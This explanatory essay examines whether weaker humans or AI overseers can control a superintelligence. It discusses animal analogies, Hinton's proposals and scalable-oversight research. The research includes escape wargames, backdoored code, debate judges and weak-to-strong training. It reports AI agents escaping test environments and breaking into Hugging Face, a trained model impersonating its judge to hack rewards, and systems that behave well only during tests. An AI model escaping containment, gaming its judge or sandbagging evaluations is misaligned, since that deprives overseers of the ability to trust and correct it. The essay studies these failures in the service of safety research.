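When the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. When the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. This threshold keeps rising as the AI improves, until almost any reviewer would do better to leave the answers alone.

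In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an AI that read X-rays more accurately than about three quarters of radiologists. When radiologists were given the AI's assessments, they moved their own towards them but became no more accurate on average, even though the AI should have helped most of them. They presumably misjudged which of its assessments to follow and which to ignore.

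More recent reports are mixed. Fortune (2025), in an article on AI-generated advertising, says a growing body of research finds that the AI alone often produces the best results, though much depends on how people and the AI work together. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that AI assistants made people better forecasters. But people can improve with an assistant and still do worse than the assistant alone, as usually happened in the meta-analysis.

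People are most likely to help when they have information that the machine lacks. *Don't Touch the Computer* uses the standard example of a broken leg. A model may predict very well what somebody will do this evening, but if it can't represent a broken leg, anyone who has seen the plaster cast should overrule it. The management scholar Gérard Cachon, whom Wharton quotes, thinks that knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in is a separate skill from reviewing or fixing what the AI produces. A superintelligence would have far fewer such gaps in its information. If it could also detect the broken leg, its overseer would need some other reason to step in.

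### The arbiter at the chessboard

A chess arbiter rated 1500 couldn't improve any of Carlsen's moves, but can still search him for a phone, stop the clock and declare the game lost. So a person can have authority over a result without being able to make it better. A brilliant assistant can be in the opposite position, improving every decision without the power to refuse one.

An overseer needs authority and enough judgement to use it when it matters, but doesn't have to improve the average result. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer stops half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. The share of decisions handled correctly falls from 99% to about 97.5%, so the reviewer has done harm by the standard of the meta-analysis. But if each wrong decision that goes through costs £100,000, and each right one that is stopped costs £1,000 in delay,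 the reviewer has cut the losses from £1 million to about £520,000.

The reviewer in this example still has to catch half of the mistakes. A reviewer who approved everything would have the same authority but save nothing, and one who stopped decisions at random would have to stop most of them to save much. The arbiter's job is easier, because finding a phone takes no skill at chess. Ordinary people with good instruments might manage if the danger from a superintelligence came mainly from breaking clear rules, such as a ban on copying itself, but they would need to understand its plans if the danger came from plans that broke no rule and ended badly.

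Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on limits that don't require people to be as capable as the AI. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, even if nobody knows why. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI in similar ways even if its goals don't match theirs, and their guide says this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect more and more human work to consist of such control.

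A halt only gives people time, and somebody still has to decide whether to restart the system. It also works only if the system can't get round it, which is more plausible for trading software than for a superintelligence with its own plans. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they don't claim to see that far ahead. Their essay deals with AI far more advanced than today's, but they say they don't know what comes after it. So their argument is strongest for the systems people will have to oversee before anything like a superintelligence exists.

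Even there, people have to want to keep their authority. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that companies in a race have a reason to tolerate errors. Alexander adds that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for hospital approval. A company that measures its human reviewers by average accuracy would also find that they lower it, and might remove them to save money even if they were preventing its most expensive mistakes.

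## Does it matter that humans build the AI?

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees "did nothing to intentionally steer" the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents and how much power they give them. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important weakness in the animal comparison than the fact that chimpanzees never ruled mice. For example, a company that can dismiss an AI's human reviewers can also retrain the AI or decide not to build it.

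Developers choose the data that an AI learns from and the behaviour they reward. They can save a copy of the AI, run thousands of tests and return to the saved version if they dislike the results, which a parent cannot do with a child. They also decide whether the AI has access to the internet and whether it runs at all.

Developers can also train a system to avoid seeking power, whereas evolution often favoured animals that gained power over others. Carlsmith thinks this training might not be very hard if developers actively try. He doesn't count on it, because power is useful for almost any goal, whether a system evolved or was trained.

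### Designing a bridge and training a network

The usual reply is that developers have much less control over an AI than engineers have over a bridge. Engineers choose every cable and understand the physics well enough to calculate how the bridge will behave in a storm before building it. Developers of a neural network write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well on its tasks. They choose the size of the network, the data and the scoring, but nobody chooses the numbers or fully understands what they do. Developers have to experiment on the finished system to find out what it has learned and how it is likely to behave.

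Carlsmith expects researchers to get better at understanding these networks, but companies can train and sell larger ones without waiting for that progress. He also thinks people might struggle to predict an agent much cleverer than themselves, even if they understood how it worked.

A system can earn a perfect score in training and still learn the wrong goal. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward an AI for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead. The developers have rewarded exactly what they wanted, and they won't notice the problem until somebody puts the arrow elsewhere. Anyone who thinks of moving the arrow can easily correct the mistake, but a complicated task may contain many cues like this that nobody thinks of.

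People who expect this problem to be common often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. Carlsmith finds the parallel between evolution and current training methods "somewhat sobering", and says that controlling the process doesn't guarantee enough control over the result. But he leaves open how often such failures would happen. A system clever enough to understand what its developers want might score best because it has come to want the same thing.

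The parallel is also flawed because nobody was watching evolution, whereas developers who noticed their system doing the equivalent of using contraception could change the training and start again. People today also grew up in the modern world, rather than learning their habits on the savannah and then moving to cities, so a child's upbringing may resemble AI training at least as closely as evolution does. Contraception shows that selecting for a result need not produce a creature that wants it, but we can't infer from it how often AI training will go wrong in this way.

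### Golden retrievers

Critics who prefer the golden retriever to the chimpanzee are choosing an animal whose temperament people deliberately shaped. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes and let only the tamest reproduce. Within about ten generations, some were wagging their tails at people.

Breeders influence animals by choosing which ones reproduce. Developers already do something similar when they reward behaviour they like and discard versions that behave badly. They can also work much faster than Belyaev, who had to wait a year for each generation.

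The comparison with fox breeding is limited because the breeder was much cleverer than the foxes. A fox that wanted to bite the experimenter's hand didn't know that biting would end its line, so it had no reason to hold back. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate AI systems, half of them with bad intentions, and a test that catches 90% of the bad ones. Fifty good systems and five bad ones pass, so about 9% of the survivors are bad. If the bad systems can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, all fifty bad systems pass too, so half of the survivors are bad, and repeating the test on later versions wouldn't help.

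Even very simple programs can evolve to defeat a test. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves too quickly. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and start again afterwards, though none of them understood what a test was. Hinton jokingly calls the same danger in AI the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests (ABC Color).

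Selection can also favour things that people are trying to get rid of. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) observes that the pests and bacteria that best survive our attacks are the ones that reproduce. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. They have managed to tame only a few dozen animal species, so the retriever is an unusual success.

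### Hinton's tiger cub

Hinton compares AI to a cute tiger cub. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying in April 2025 that anyone who can't be very sure the grown tiger won't want to kill them "should worry". Smith compared an adult tiger with his pet rabbit, whereas Hinton's comparison concerns the period before the tiger grows up, when its owner can still pick it up.

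The owner can influence the cub because the cub is weak. Developers already have the same kind of influence over AI, for as long as their systems are weaker than the people running them. But their job is to make the systems stronger, and they lose this influence by doing so.

But an AI's developers may be able to change what it wants, whereas a cub's owner can't change its instincts. A contributor to *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that a tiger is far more like us than we have any prior reason to expect an AI to be. Any resemblance an AI does have to us comes from people shaping it, and the contributor doesn't expect malice or bitterness from an AI unless its developers make it capable of them. This is a fair criticism of the tiger comparison, although a system could harm people without malice, as the builders in Harris's analogy harm ants.

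In October 2026, Hinton said that getting rid of the tiger is not an option because AI offers too many benefits. He proposed instead making the grown tiger care about its owner.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Most animal comparisons put the more intelligent side in charge. Hinton calls a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of the less intelligent side controlling the more intelligent one. A baby's cry can determine what its far more capable mother does, because her instincts push her to respond. He proposes that developers give AI systems something like these instincts, so that the systems care more about people than about themselves.

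A mother and her baby may not be the only model of a less intelligent party influencing a more intelligent one. A dog can get its owner out of bed by scratching at the door, and presidents direct physicists. But the mother is a good example because her concern for the baby doesn't depend on the baby being strong, useful or able to pay her.

Hinton's mother analogy also helps address the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code. He argues that a mother might wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep that concern. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports Hinton, since it predicts that a system will tend to protect whatever goals it has. But a system would protect a faulty instinct just as firmly. If developers made it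 care about people's safety but not their freedom, it might keep them indoors and resist anyone who tried to correct it.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct. Hinton himself said he didn't know how to do it technically, according to Entrepreneur. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that researchers have no reliable method for making future superintelligent systems consistently put human safety first. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favours simpler hard-wired guardrails, including "submission to humans" and empathy (illuminem). His proposal faces much the same difficulty, because developers who train a network can't simply write empathy into it.

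In Hinton's example of a baby influencing its mother, the mother made the baby, and her instincts to care for it evolved over millions of years. The example therefore shows that a weaker party can influence a stronger one, but not that a weaker party can build a stronger one that cares about it.

A baby's influence also falls short of oversight. It can make its mother come, but it can't judge whether she has chosen the right medicine, and she will give it the medicine even if it protests. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it" and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Parents usually expect their children to take charge of their own lives eventually, but people cared for by a superintelligence might never do so. In a slide at a talk in Toronto, Hinton hoped that AI would want people to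 realise "their full but rather limited potential". He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit).

### What happened in 2026

Developers have already had to use some of the advantages that come from building the AI. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had left their test environments and broken into other systems, and Meta disclosed a similar break-in the next month (Egan, in *Godfather of AI*). In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company (Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*).

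OpenAI then used its authority to stop training and hold back a release. Axios reported in August that the company had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

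These pauses are good evidence for Carlsmith's objection, because gorillas have no comparable way to pause humanity while they decide how to respond. The developers found out what their systems had done, stopped training and kept a model from the public, even though delays are expensive in a competitive industry.

But the developers didn't find out quickly. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests going back to April. The first pause didn't solve the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and by its own account another agent went beyond its limits during training on 20 September.

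At a conference in August, Hinton said he didn't believe people could keep control of AI "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". He expects systems to get better at escaping as they get smarter. But he also thought people might make AI care about them "because we're still in control". The incidents support both remarks, since the systems got past limits their makers had set, but the makers could still stop them.

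The incidents are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would accept correction. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist at the same conference, described the agents as amoral rather than evil and said they were just trying to complete their goals. OpenAI stopped them, but we can't tell from that whether it could stop a much more capable system that had expected the pause and prepared for it.

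### How long could the advantage last?

The developers' advantage is greatest before training, because the system doesn't exist yet and can't resist them. It is still large during training, when they can stop the run, return to an earlier version or change what they reward if they notice something is wrong. It shrinks once the system is in use, because customers come to depend on it and there may be copies that the developers can't edit or delete because they don't control the computers that hold them.

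The phrase "humans build the AI" also obscures that a few companies do most of the building. One company can decline to train a superintelligence, but it can't make that decision for its competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Unless developers or governments can agree, humanity may be unable to choose not to build superintelligence, even if each company can.

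Engineers made aircraft and rockets safer partly by learning from crashes. Hinton compared the Hugging Face incident to the partial nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He expects something more like Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as an AI attack that causes a huge power cut. He thinks people could recover from that and might then take the danger seriously (Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*). But he says there would be no second chance if an AI took over. Developers can learn from an accident only if they can still change the system afterwards.

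Carlsmith divides the builders' task into two parts. They have to give the system goals that don't lead it to seek power in some range of situations, and then keep it within that range. Someone who hires a contractor who isn't entirely honest relies mostly on the second part, by not giving him access to the company's bank account. That restriction is less reliable if the contractor is an excellent hacker. A superintelligence would be even better at getting around restrictions, and it would face situations that nobody had foreseen, including some it had created.

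For the makers' advantage to last, then, it would have to come almost entirely from the first part. Before the system became able to fool their tests, developers would need good evidence that it would be willing to accept correction even in situations they hadn't tested. This willingness would also have to survive any changes the system made to itself and carry over to any successors it built. The mother in Hinton's analogy has a disposition that lasts in roughly this way, but she could still overrule the baby. Weaker AI systems that developers already trust might help them check for a lasting willingness to accept correction, if a weaker overseer can reliably judge a stronger system.

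## What happens when weaker overseers are tested?

Researchers can use existing AI systems to study whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system. Methods meant to let weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems are called scalable oversight. In experiments on these methods, researchers can replace one AI overseer with a slightly better one and measure how much more often it succeeds at the same task. This is an advantage over comparisons with animals, since nobody can make a gorilla slightly smarter and see whether it gets more say over its reserve.

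### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two unequal players, an overseer called the Guard and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Language models played both roles against one another, and each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

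They expected a model's rating at a particular game, E, to depend on its general rating, g, in this way:

E = E₁ if g is at or below g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a player is hopeless and a little more intelligence doesn't help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above g₂, the player has reached the ceiling for the task, as a competent player of noughts and crosses has. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the player's ability at the game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this linear relationship is a simplification.

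Engels and colleagues checked this pattern on a version of Nim where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and then 16 is certain to win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can make the two moves add up to five. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game. The results roughly followed the predicted curve, with an upper plateau where models had discovered the winning method. The weaker models fitted the curve less closely, perhaps because Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like.

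The researchers then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret killer, who eliminates a villager each night. The villagers are the Guards. Generally abler models were better in both roles, but ability helped the villagers more.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, the Guard, picks one. Abler judges did better, whereas abler debaters gained nothing overall, presumably because each faced an equally able opponent.
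- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects it. Ability helped the Houdinis much more than the Guards.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and decides who won. Abler monitors did better, but abler escapers did about as well as the others.

### A chain of overseers

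If the gap between an overseer and a superintelligence is too large, people might divide it into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. With n steps, each Guard faces a Houdini ahead of it by only 1/n of the total gap. But every step has to succeed, so the chance of success for the whole chain is

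p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Whether adding steps helps depends on the game. Suppose the total gap is 800 points and each point of general ability adds one point in both roles. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds about 1% of the time, and two steps of 400 points are slightly worse, at 0.8%. If a Guard instead has a 600-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, one step succeeds 24% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 68%. Adding many more steps lowers the figure again, because each new step is another chance to fail.

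Engels and colleagues estimated the best result nested oversight could achieve in each of their games when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

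The same gap therefore gives very different results in different games, and the estimated rates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. The Debate figure looks much better than it is because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

The low figure for Wargames probably has little to do with the capability gap. More capable escapers did no better than weaker ones, so the game must have been hard for the monitors regardless of their opponent.

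Backdoor Code is the most worrying game for people who hope to use AI to inspect AI, but its 10% estimate comes from extending the Houdinis' steep line to models that nobody had tested. In the tests, even the strongest Houdinis didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better. The line might flatten once models can produce a working flaw every time, or it might keep rising if later models learn to hide their flaws better.

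Engels and colleagues wanted to give oversight a numerical safety standard like those for other dangerous technologies. American aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. None of their estimates for oversight is close to meeting such a standard. They also point out that small risks accumulate. If oversight fails with probability p each round and one failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. Even at a 1% risk per round, that chance falls below half after 69 rounds.

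### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer might not need to catch a stronger system's mistakes if it could train the system to behave well in the first place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on the labels. They measured success as

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

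where the ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap.

When researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when they also trained it to favor its own confident answers over its teacher's. GPT-4 could outperform its teacher because it had already learned a great deal in its original training, so the labels mostly had to show it which task to do.

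The method worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a skill developers use to train their systems. The student usually recovered only about 10% on this task. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing from the weakest teachers. Several small steps worked better than one large one in chess, which supports the idea of nested oversight. They helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

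Even the good results may be a poor guide to superhuman systems. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the language tasks, but no such text exists for a task that only a superintelligence can do. A superhuman system might also be good at predicting what its human teachers would say, mistakes included, and learn to do that instead of the task. More teaching may not help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and others in which adding more examples labelled by the weak model eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the gap between the two models was large. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the weak teacher and from what the training rewards.

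### Debates before a weaker judge

In a debate, each strong system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer, and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

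These judges were weaker only because they hadn't read the story. They also had a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the story, which gave them some evidence the debaters couldn't fake. When Zachary Kenton and others tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks where the judge could see everything, they found much smaller benefits or none.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems, a critic assess the answer and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score on a standard measure of telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. The paper's explanation is that in these pairings the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than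 the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken.

One successful judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the stronger model. This is encouraging because it shows that an overseer can learn from a critic even when it could rarely do the work itself. But in these tests the critic could point to evidence that the judge could check, such as a specific mismatch in a puzzle or an input that made a program fail. A critic reviewing a plan to rebuild a power grid might have no evidence that is so easy to check.

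### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

The newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger debater. It recruited 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated developments that most people know little about. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

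Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The comparison favours debate, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may just be a return towards that level. An accuracy of 57.6% is much too low for an overseer who has to approve something dangerous.

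Combining judges' votes helped. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges' votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. In a pooled sample, judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up just over a quarter of the sample. An overseer could therefore act on confident judgements and investigate the rest, if there were time.

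AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers planted no belief in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is behind the debaters, but not too far behind. The human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they were presumably furthest behind and still improved. The researchers treat the suggestion as tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

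An earlier experiment with human judges also favoured debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, but AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people who can see an AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right.

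### When the stronger system learns about its judge

Most of these debaters had no chance to learn their judge's weaknesses, but an AI in training has that chance because the judge's verdicts determine what it learns. It may discover how to win approval without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems while a smaller model judged its answers. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to write remarks that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training. The judge's rewards kept rising while the answers got worse.

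Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who didn't know the right answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the stronger model exploited it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. Elasky and colleagues had found that such replies added almost nothing, but they hadn't trained their models to debate.

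With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge believed them. In early trials, the critic also won nearly every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its words. A word limit had also removed much of AI's advantage over the elite human debaters. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction of this kind, debaters will probably learn to exploit their judge.

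### From a gradual curve to a leap between species

All these gaps are small compared with the one between humans and ants. The models that Engels and colleagues tested had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The Elo formula implies that people would prefer the weakest model's answer to the strongest's about one time in six. Even at a gap of 400 points, wider than any in the study, people would still prefer the weaker model's answer one time in eleven, whereas an ant can't answer at all. The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

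The curves also may not apply to a system that was really trying to escape. Engels and colleagues told their Houdinis to be deceptive, which is different from training a system that deceives people without being told to. Such a system might also lose on purpose if it recognised a test, which would make oversight look safer than it was. In addition, most of the overseers were AI models. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training, and that a human overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in different ways. People might miss things that an AI judge would notice, or resist tricks that work on AI models.

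Even so, given these curves, someone arguing from chimpanzees has to show that humans are on the lower plateau for the tasks that matter in overseeing a superintelligence. A chimpanzee is on the lower plateau of every game in the study, because it can't inspect a program or judge a debate. Humans could be there for some tasks and not others, and a good critic could change their position. A large gap in general intelligence isn't enough to show where they are, because the same 400-point gap produced very different estimates in different games.

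A gradual curve isn't necessarily reassuring, because a series of modest improvements in AI could take people from fairly reliable oversight to almost none.

Developers can test whether each AI system is able to oversee the next, whereas chimpanzees had no series of slightly smarter apes to oversee early humans for them. Developers can also stop when the success rate gets too low, and the right stopping point may differ between writing software and judging scientific claims. They would have to base the decision to stop on measurements from weaker systems than the one they were about to build.
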